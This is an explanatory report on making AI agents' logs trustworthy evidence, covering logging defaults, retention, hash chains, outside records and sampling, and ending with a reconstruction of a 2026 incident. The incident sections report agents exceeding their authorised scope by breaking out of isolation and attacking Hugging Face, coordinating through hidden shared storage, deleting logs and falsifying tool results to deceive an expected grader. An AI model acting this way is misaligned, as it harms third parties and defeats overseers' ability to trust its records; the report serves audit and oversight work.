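Default settings determine what most firms capture, because few people change them. In 2025, Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export left out the text of users' prompts unless the operator switched it on. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, included the inputs and outputs of models and tools unless the developer switched them off. Two firms with nearly identical agents could therefore have very different evidence simply because neither changed the defaults.

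Entries can also disappear under load. OpenTelemetry's software usually collects spans in a buffer and sends them in batches. When the buffer is full, by default at 2,048 spans, the software discards new ones. An agent stuck in a loop could fill the buffer, and some records of the loop would then be lost.

Sampling means keeping only some traces to save money. OpenTelemetry keeps them all by default, but operators of busy services often keep only a fraction. If the furniture maker kept a random 10% of its nightly runs, it would have a 10% chance of having the run that made the payment. Explaining the payment also requires the run of March 3, and the chance of having both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Some systems wait until a run ends and keep those with errors or long delays. They would probably discard both runs, because the assistant read an email, updated a record and paid an invoice without an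 error.

Short retention does the most damage when a problem is discovered late. The supplier called on March 31. With 14 days' retention, the firm would already have lost the logs of both runs. With 30 days, it would lose those of the March 3 run two days after the call. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's draft would require the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others.

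If a log has no entry for an event, the event may not have happened, or the software may have skipped it when sampling events, dropped or deleted the entry, or been set not to record it. An inspector should therefore ask for the logging settings that applied at the time. Sharif's format has a record for configuration changes, which a firm could also use for changes to the logging settings.

### What storage costs

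Metadata takes little space. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. At that size, an agent that writes 10,000 records a day would produce about 2.9 to 7.3 gigabytes a year.

Text can take far more, because many scaffolds resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose the purchasing assistant calls the model 60 times a night. The first input is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, here taken as four bytes), and each step adds 1,500 tokens. For n calls, a first input of a tokens and b new tokens per step, the inputs total

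n × a + b × n(n − 1)/2 = 600,000 + 2,655,000 = 3,255,000 tokens,

or about 13 megabytes. The conversation itself contains only 10,000 + 60 × 1,500 = 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. The rest is repetition.

The table below shows the totals before compression if the assistant also writes 150 log entries a night at 2,000 bytes each. The last column is for a company that runs 100,000 such sessions a day.

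| What the firm keeps | One night | One year | One year at 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries only | 0.3 MB | 0.11 GB | 11 TB |
| Entries, plus each piece of text once | 0.7 MB | 0.26 GB | 26 TB |
| Entries, plus the full input of every call | 13.3 MB | 4.9 GB | 486 TB |

At an assumed €0.02 per gigabyte per month, the furniture maker would pay about €0.10 a month to store everything it logs in a year. The large company would pay about €9,700 a month to store full inputs, but only about €510 if it stored each piece of text once. Monitoring services that charge for processing and searching logs can cost many times more than plain storage, so a firm might send them only the metadata.

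A log that stores each piece of text only once works as evidence only if it also lists which pieces the scaffold sent in each call, and in what order. Without these lists, an investigator couldn't reconstruct the context window. At 32 bytes per reference, they would add about 0.06 megabytes a night.

ISO/IEC also warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. A delay of a few milliseconds per entry is irrelevant for an assistant that works overnight, but it matters more for an agent that handles thousands of actions a second.

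### What privacy costs

Suppose the assistant reads 20 supplier emails a night, spread evenly over its 60 calls. Over a year, that is 7,300 emails with names, phone numbers and sometimes bank details. If the firm stores each piece of text once, its log contains one copy of each email. If it stores the full input to every call, each email reappears in every later call that night, about 30 times on average, and the log contains roughly 219,000 copies. When a supplier's former employee asks the firm to erase their data, the firm has to find every copy that contains it.

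The longer logs are kept, the more a thief could take. A break-in would expose about 600 emails if logs are kept for 30 days, and 7,300 if they are kept for a year.

Hashes reduce this exposure less than they appear to, because a thief who knows most of a record may be able to guess the rest and check each guess against the hash. Sharif describes a hash of the full content as impossible to reverse, which is fair for long, unpredictable text. But if only eight digits of the account number in a payment request are unknown, a computer that tests a million possibilities a second would get through all 100 million in 100 seconds. The firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and storing the key elsewhere, though investigators would then need the key to check a surviving copy.

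Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that shared trace numbers let outside services connect a user's activities and work out the size and shape of a workflow, even when the log records no content. A haulier that received the furniture maker's trace numbers might learn how many agents and people had handled an order. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company replace the internal details with an opaque identifier before the data leaves its systems, and keep the key to that identifier in-house.

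### How much text to keep

The main reason to log full content is that nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. ISO/IEC similarly says in its draft that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. On March 3, the new account number was one line in one of 20 emails, so a record that the assistant "read an email and updated a supplier" would have been accurate but nearly useless. The exact input is also the best evidence of what the model received, and the firm may need it to defend itself if the supplier accuses it of carelessness.

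Most runs never lead to a dispute, however, so full capture means storing thousands of people's messages for the sake of a few incidents. The store also becomes a target for attackers, particularly if it contains passwords or access keys. Suppliers may have shared prices in confidence without expecting the furniture maker to keep a second copy. The minimum record above would have been enough to lead an investigator to the right memory entry and the right night, and the mail server might then have supplied the email.

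The minimum record seems to me the right starting point, but only if it includes the state the agent read and wrote. A firm can then add text in ways that limit exposure. None of the proposed formats guarantees that this state is recorded, and without it the argument for minimal logging is much weaker.

Redaction removes sensitive details before the software stores the text. It should always remove passwords, since an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not the secret. Bank details are harder to redact because they are the evidence in this case. The firm could replace each account number with a consistent label, such as "account A" or "account B", and store the list matching labels to numbers separately. An investigator could then see that the account had changed without seeing either number.

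With tiered retention, the firm keeps different material for different periods. It might keep log entries for a year and text for 90 days, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports a problem. The firm would then keep the email of March 3 until June 1, two months after the supplier's call. A firm whose suppliers usually take four months to ask about an unpaid invoice would need to keep text longer.

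Sealed storage keeps the full text encrypted, and an outside auditor or lawyer holds the key. The scaffold can add to the store every night, but the firm's own staff can't read it. The main drawbacks are that losing the key destroys the evidence, and that the firm can't easily find one person's data to erase it. The firm could use a separate key for each supplier and have the keyholder destroy that key when the firm needs to erase the supplier's data, though this would also destroy any evidence in the text.

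## How altered, false or missing records are detected

The log entry for the March 10 payment shows which account received the money and which version of the bank details was used. The timber supplier has little reason to trust the entry, because the furniture maker keeps the log and would rather not take the blame.

A log can be wrong because someone changed an entry after the scaffold wrote it, because the scaffold wrote a false entry, or because an event produced no entry. Cryptographic seals, such as hash chains and signatures, can expose later changes, especially if someone outside the firm holds a copy of the seal. They can't show that an entry was true when the scaffold wrote it, so an investigator has to compare it with a record from another source. To find missing entries, the investigator checks the other source for events that the log lacks.

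### Chaining the entries together

A record's hash, or digital fingerprint, changes completely if somebody alters a single character. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new record and on the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)),

where r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, h(i) is the resulting hash, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to timestamp documents.

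These five records are from the purchasing assistant's run on March 10. The hashes are invented, and they are shortened because a common hash function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters.

| i | Record r(i) | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 Nightly run starts | 3f1a |
| 2 | 02:16 Reads invoice 2291 for €8,400 | c07e |
| 3 | 02:19 Looks up bank details: account ending in 4471 | 91b4 |
| 4 | 02:20 Submits payment of €8,400 to account ending in 4471 | 5d2c |
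| 5 | 02:31 Run ends | e86f |

Suppose an employee later changes the account in record 3 to the one ending in 2210, so that the assistant appears to have ignored correct bank details. Anyone who recalculates record 3's hash from c07e and the altered record will get a different value, say 2ab9, instead of 91b4. If the employee replaces 91b4 with 2ab9, record 4's hash will no longer match, because the scaffold calculated it from 91b4.

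The employee can get around this by recalculating every hash from record 3 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is valid but ends in a different hash, say 70d3. Only someone who had kept the original e86f could tell that the log had changed.

Removing records from the end is even easier, because records 1 to 4 form a valid chain on their own. The employee could delete record 5 without recalculating anything. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for biosecurity screening, therefore has the checker compare the log with a final hash and record count stored elsewhere. The furniture maker could email both to its accountant at the end of every run, though an employee could still change a record before the email went out.

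A firm can also mix a secret key into each hash, so that an intruder who lacks the key can't recalculate the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, with 100 trials of each on logs of ten entries, and detected all 500 cases. The result is limited because the simulated intruder never had the key, and the deletion test removed an entry from the middle of the log, where a chain detects deletions best, rather than from the end.

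In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A plain hash chain detected every reordering, but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last entry because, in their design, each entry's hash is stored in the next entry, and no entry follows the last one.

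A good checking program also reports what kind of break it found. The checker in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, distinguishes between gaps in the numbering, broken links and altered entries. This helps investigators because a gap suggests a deletion, while an altered entry with intact numbering suggests an edit. A crash or a damaged disk can also break a chain, so a break doesn't prove intent to deceive.

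Lawfully erasing a record, such as when a supplier's employee asks the firm to delete their data, would normally break the chain. Sharif would replace the record with a marker containing the original record's hash, so that a checker can accept the break. But somebody could then remove an inconvenient record and label the removal a privacy request. *aiAuthZ* calculates its hashes from fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself, so the firm can erase the content while the chain stays valid and the outcome of each decision remains readable.

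### Proving that one record belongs to a large log

An outsider who checks one record against the final hash of a chain also needs all the later records. The furniture maker may not want to show the timber supplier its payments to everyone else. A Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in pairs, lets the supplier check its own record without seeing the others.

For the first four records above, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, giving one hash for records 1 and 2 and another for records 3 and 4. It hashes those two together to get a single root. To prove that the payment in record 4 belongs to the log, the firm gives the supplier record 4, the hash of record 3, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The supplier hashes record 4, combines the result with the hash of record 3, combines that with the hash of records 1 and 2, and compares the final hash with a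 root that the firm published earlier.

The proof for four records takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so n records need about log₂(n) hashes, rounded up. A log of 70,000 records needs 17, because 70,000 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 544 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs a 3-kilobyte proof. Web browsers already rely on this structure through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites.

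A second type of proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. An auditor who kept the February root could use such a proof to check that nobody had since rewritten February's records.

### Signatures and outside copies

The signer of a record creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Signatures are more useful to outsiders than keyed hashes, because anyone who can check a keyed hash has the secret needed to forge one. But a signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the record, so if the furniture maker holds that key, it can rewrite its log and sign the new version.

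The firm could also keep two logs. It might show the supplier one in which the assistant used the details it had on file, and show its insurer another in which the bookkeeper had approved the payment. Each could have a valid chain and valid signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fork. Neither their hash chain nor their Merkle tree detected any of the ten forks they tried, but they detected all ten after recording the original log's roots on a public blockchain, which many unrelated computers copy.

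The outside holder can be a timestamping authority or a transparency log instead of a blockchain. A timestamping authority can sign a hash together with the time it received it, which proves that the record existed by then. A transparency log, run by another organisation, accepts new entries but no changes, and gives the firm a receipt for each entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. If the furniture maker and its suppliers all trust the same accountant, the nightly email is probably enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when a firm runs its own append-only log, others still have to trust the firm.

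These methods add little delay or expense. The full system from Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds for a typical entry, and they project that anchoring 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain in batches of 100 would cost $2.30. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. Sharif estimates that a signature takes one to two milliseconds and an outside timestamp 50 to 200. An agent's model usually takes much longer than that to reply.

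A hash held by an outsider can show that a record has changed, but restoring the original requires a full copy held by someone else. Sharif recommends keeping a second, append-only store, run by a party other than the agent's operator, and comparing it with the first every hour or day.

### A valid seal on a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain ensures that an agent's record is true. They added a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and made its scaffold write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs the scaffold left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the scaffold wrote them.

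Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the original reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, but the saved records still looked orderly.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no seal on a log can reveal an action that was never logged. The argument applies to two possible histories of the furniture maker's assistant. In one, the assistant makes two authorised payments and logs both. In the other, it also makes an unauthorised third payment but logs only the first two. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and valid signatures. A method that reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion in both cases,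 so it can never confirm that every payment was authorised.

The proof applies to signatures, hash chains and outside copies of hashes because they protect only the entries that the firm submits.

### Comparing sources the agent does not control

An investigator needs a record from a source that neither the agent nor its scaffold can alter, and has to check the agent's log against that record and the record against the log. A logged payment with no matching bank transfer may be false, or the bank may have rejected it. A bank transfer missing from the log suggests that the log is incomplete.

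| Outside source | What to compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool host, such as the bank or mail server | Each transfer or email against a log entry | Who acted, if a person and the agent share a login |
| Network records from a firewall or proxy | Connections against logged actions at the same time | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Model provider's billing records | Number of model calls and amount of text against the log | Which call is missing and what it contained |
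| Sequence numbers assigned by another system | Gaps in the numbers that appear in the log | Events that never received a number |

If the model provider bills for 60 calls on March 10 and the log contains 57, three calls are missing from the log. The bill doesn't show which ones, and the cause may be harmless, such as automatic retries. Billing records are still useful because they contain no supplier's data and are often kept longer than the transcripts.

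How well sequence numbers reveal missing records depends on the system that assigns them. If the scaffold numbers its own entries, an event it never logs gets no number and leaves no gap in the sequence. A number from a separate payment queue is better evidence. If the log goes from PAY-17 to PAY-19, the investigator can look up PAY-18 in the queue's records.

Log entries also need enough detail to be matched to specific actions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording an action and recording enough to reconstruct it. An entry that said only "payment submitted" would record the action, but an investigator couldn't tell which of several transfers it described.

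Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work. They put a second recorder outside the scaffold, where it logged every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file the agent changed. Software then looked for entries that were in only one of the two records. It caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed.

In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules for comparing the records before running three coding agents 84 times. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, and the check for omissions flagged only replies that SWE-agent had dropped. An earlier test in five record formats found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when using the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. Further exceptions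 reduced that to one, but the researchers wrote some of them after reading the records.

The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the comparison would miss, in two rounds of 50 attempts. Across both rounds, the original check caught all 65 passages with new wording and missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter check let each outside record match only one entry. The researchers repaired it after the first round, and it caught all 50 passages in the second. The furniture maker's investigator should also match each outside record to only one entry, so that one bank transfer can't account for two logged payments.

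An outside record can also contain a falsehood if the scaffold passes false information to the model. In 14 runs, the researchers altered the output of a failing software test before it reached the model or the log, so the recorder's copy of the messages contained the same false result. The recorder had separately logged the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to hide. Similarly, if the purchasing assistant's scaffold had altered an email before passing it to the model, the provider's copy would match the false log, and the investigator would need the original from the mail server.

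The operator could tamper with the second recorder too. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched exactly. This check works only while the provider still has its copies.

These are the best measurements available, but they come from coding tasks that lasted seven minutes at most. A purchasing assistant that deals with a bank, a mail server and several suppliers would need a separate comparison for each. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models made those judgments from the source code, and two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

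A mismatch between two records may not show what happened. In a constructed example from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the account. Zhao treats the fourth email as undecided until another record identifies the sender. One proven violation disproves a claim that every email was authorised, but confirming the claim requires a record that covers every email.

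Kuehlewind and Birkholz's auditing design collects separate records from users, agents and outside services, and it fails if every party hides the same event. They acknowledge that it can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened or an operator that colludes with all the other parties.

### Hardware attestation

Even a reliable outside recorder captures only the agent's actions that pass through it, and an outsider may wonder whether the firm switched it off or modified it. Hardware attestation can provide some evidence that the approved recording program was running. A special processor runs the program in an isolated area, calculates the program's hash, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The supplier's auditor can then check whether the hash matches that of a published, inspected version.

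Bindschaedler and colleagues propose attestation for the gateway that carries an agent's tool calls, but they haven't built it. They note that an attacker might steal the attestation key or find a channel outside the protected area. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also include attestation in their design, and would record its absence for auditors.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it works properly. An attested copy of SWE-agent would still have dropped the model's replies, because its published code did so. Attestation also can't show that an agent had no other route, such as the command tool through which the purchasing assistant might send payments to the bank directly. The firm would have to block that route, for instance by having the bank accept payments only from the gateway.

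### How many transcripts to check

Comparing every transcript with outside records can be expensive, so auditors often check a random sample. If a share p of the transcripts contain a false entry, the chance that a sample of n includes none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 7%, which is the share of spoofed transcripts that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A sample of 30 would miss all the false entries with probability 0.93³⁰, or about 11%. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs

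n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.93) = 41.3,

or 42 transcripts.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every false entry they read. If the reader recognises only a share d of them, the chance of finding none rises to (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

Dai and colleagues measured how well readers recognize altered records by giving them 115 records with one careful alteration each, along with the 115 originals. The table applies the measured rates to the 7% example. Its last column estimates how many genuine transcripts the reader would wrongly flag in a sample of the required size.

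| Reader | Altered records noticed | Originals wrongly flagged | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 0% | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 86 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 86 | 16 |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% | 115 | 11 |

An auditor who read 42 transcripts as reliably as Claude Sonnet 5 did would have a 23% chance of finding no alterations, rather than 5%. Gemini appears to need the smallest sample, but an auditor using it would have to investigate about 19 false alarms to find about three real alterations.

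Even these figures assume that the reader's mistakes are independent. If one method produced all the false entries and the reader can't recognise its results, d is zero and no sample is large enough to reveal them. Something similar can happen when AI models read the transcripts. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, describes his team's AI analysis as "very credulous" because the agents' reasoning often swayed it.

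Comparing transcripts with independent records is more effective than reading more transcripts. If an auditor checked each sampled transcript this way and caught 64 of every 66 alterations, a sample of 43 would be enough. That rate comes from coding agents, and an auditor would need to measure it again for other work.

The formula also requires the auditor, not the firm, to choose the sample at random from a complete list of runs. The sample can't include runs that have no transcript, so the auditor should first compare the list with billing records or the scheduler's history.

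Sampling works poorly when false entries are rare. If 1% of transcripts contained one, even a perfect reader would need to read 299 for the same 95% chance of finding one. If the furniture maker had altered the transcript of a single night in a year of 365 runs, the auditor would have to read 347 of them for that chance. It would be quicker to start with the disputed bank transfer and check the runs connected to it.

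## How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to reconstruct several days of activity by about 700 AI agents. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But some of them exchanged messages through shared storage, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

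Hugging Face and OpenAI each published a reconstruction. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published a third reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### What each group could see

Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know at the time which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its later timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. July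 11 alone accounts for 7,677 of them, or 44%, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Most of this came from logs that the agents had left on a sandbox they used as a staging point, outside both companies. Hugging Face matched those logs with its own server records, so it could see many of the commands and their effects, but not the reasoning behind them or the agents' activity inside OpenAI.

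OpenAI had its own system logs, the agents' transcripts, and files it preserved from an outside storage account the agents had used. A table in its technical report lists events from April 20 to July 20, most timed to the minute. OpenAI found that agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It identified many of those servers from messages that the agents' software sent back, so the count could be missing servers that never sent one.

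Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. They counted over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack. They relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Sandbox logs and its own server logs | Internal logs, transcripts, preserved files | Message board and transcripts |
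| Recovered | About 17,600 actions | A dated chain of events at both companies | Who wrote to whom, and the stated reasons |
| Missed | The agents' reasoning; some encrypted material | Some activity on Hugging Face's servers, probably | Almost everything before July 7 and after July 13 |
| Could not confirm | The model responsible, until OpenAI identified it | That no other test ran software the agents had planted, though it found no sign of one | That no agent had altered the messages or subtly falsified a transcript |

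Wijk and colleagues found from the raw reasoning that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A log of its commands could have shown that an agent was careful, but not that it knew it had no permission. At the end of July, when the actions were public but the transcripts were not, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

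### How the two companies found they had the same case

For several days Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI had not yet connected its agents to any victim. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside storage account and contacted Hugging Face.

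Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI concluded only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared credentials did not prove it, because unrelated intruders can hold the same leaked password. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

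Investigators would have learned little from any one of these details. An investigator with a smaller case should save the names of accounts and servers, even if the names mean nothing at first, because another organisation may recognise them.

### Storage that nobody treated as agent memory

The agents' main message board was in a package repository that OpenAI provided so that agents could download software. The repository worked as persistent state because messages and files remained there after the agent that wrote them had stopped, even though it was not a memory feature of any agent.

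Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used the message board to hand its research notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. Other agents backed up their notes there because their machines sometimes reset. A reset could return an agent to an earlier point and erase its recent history, but its messages on the board remained.

On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed the risk, because the material they had stored was still there. An auditor who examined only the new agents' instructions and memory would not have learned how they regained access.

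OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this weeks before. On June 27, responders linked a security alert to agents using the repository as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the repository offline, replaced it, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages were. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board.

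OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that replacing the repository had erased the old messages, and they saw only one transcript from before the replacement. OpenAI's report, however, says that it preserved the old repository's storage. Both statements could be true if the new repository started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. In that case, the copy might contain the earlier messages that the outside investigators never saw.

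The investigators did receive the later board, which came from a collection of about 20 million files and folders. They worked directly with the 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention for messages. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined a sample of the rest, chosen by an AI model, and found no sign of deliberate communication. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of larger files. The investigators identified 5,855 files, of which 1,366 were incomplete or damaged. They decoded the other 4,489 but opened far fewer.

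OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages within the repository, but the agents also exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. Searches of the transcripts suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant traffic.

Agents may also have altered the board before anyone copied it. OpenAI collected the data on July 20, a week after agents had again obtained administrator access. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to delete or edit messages, and they think significant changes are unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from July 19, when the agents' access to OpenAI's systems was widest. A daily copy kept outside the repository would have let them check whether messages had been changed.

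### Measuring what was missing from the transcripts

The investigators' first set contained about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Although this was a reasonable way to find the break-in, it was poorly suited to establishing what all the agents had been doing. After the second visit, Wijk and colleagues warned that the set probably contained a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis and estimated that the set contained about 30% of it.

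For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts using a simpler rule, which selected ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the main board. To test whether this larger set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the moment when each was written:

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action in a transcript.
- For six, it found the likely author but not the action. Some of these messages came after the saved transcript ended, and others fell in periods that a reset had wiped.
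- For one, it found no author.

(The published breakdown lists seven messages in the second group, which would make 101, so one of the counts is slightly wrong.)

Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and slightly over 90% of the activity itself. Their sample is a little small to support the first figure, since one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true share of about 95%. By a separate estimate, resets had removed 3% to 4% of what these agents did after reaching the board, which is consistent with the second figure.

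The test would miss any agent that took part in the attack without using the board, because both the transcripts and the sampled messages came from there. Matching each recovered command in Hugging Face's records to a transcript could help find such agents, since they may have run the commands left unmatched. No published account describes such a comparison.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

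Agents sometimes learn the time while they work, for example when they ask the computer for the date. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spread the entries between them evenly. If entry a has the known time t(a) and entry b has the known time t(b), the estimate for an entry k between them is

t(k) = t(a) + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t(b) − t(a)).

Suppose entry 200 shows 14:00 and entry 240 shows 14:10. Entry 212 is 12/40 of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:03. If the command just before it took eight of the ten minutes, the true time would be about 14:08:30, and the estimate would be more than five minutes early.

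The investigators measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating them from the rest. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. About 280 estimates had larger errors, including one of about nine hours. The test also favours the method, because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden ones usually had close neighbours. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The known times were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

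The estimated times are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not always to determine which of two agents acted first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method became popular did. Wijk and colleagues could not tell whether the other agents had overlooked those earlier successes or the estimated times were wrong.

### Falsified transcripts

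Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The true share is probably higher. The investigators' search missed at least one agent that had falsified a result, and a more careful falsification might leave nothing to notice. The investigators think it unlikely that agents went straight from crude tests to perfect concealment, because they would have expected to see some attempts in between. That argument is fair, but it relies on the same transcripts and AI readers as the search.

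The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader. The investigators found no attempts to falsify the recorded reasoning, and agents often discussed their tampering openly in it, so it was useful for finding transcripts whose tool results needed checking.

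Many agents also edited or deleted log files on their own machines. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. But the recording system relied on the agent's machine to report each command's output, so the transcripts could still contain false results. Dai and colleagues had found the same weakness in their experiments with altered test results.

The investigators recognised the falsified results only during their third visit, in mid-August, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had published after the second visit, readers would have had no warning that some of the transcripts contained false results.

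### Why AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average were two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion. A person reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute, a model could process them in under seven minutes.

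Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to run agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They searched the full set of transcripts 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or trying to alert a human. In each search, the model read every section of every transcript, then listed and explained the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, followed up in the transcripts and wrote a report. The three investigators read selected passages themselves. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and even their summaries were too long for the investigators to check fully.

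Some mistakes were ordinary data analysis errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A database of messages built from the AI agents' reading contained about 110,000 entries, well above the investigators' main count. It probably included many messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The classifier confused transcript tampering with grader tampering so often that the investigators merged the two categories.

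Other mistakes came from believing the transcripts too readily. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-looking description. The AI agent that summarised the case did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary made the behaviour sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk's description of the analysis as "very credulous", in the press interview quoted earlier, fits this case.

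Another problem was that the investigators searched the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Repeating a sample of the searches with another company's model would have given some protection.

Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also think an investigation this large would have been impossible in six days without AI. The findings they could check against known answers, such as the estimated times, deserve more confidence than the anecdotes about motives, which they often could not check this way.

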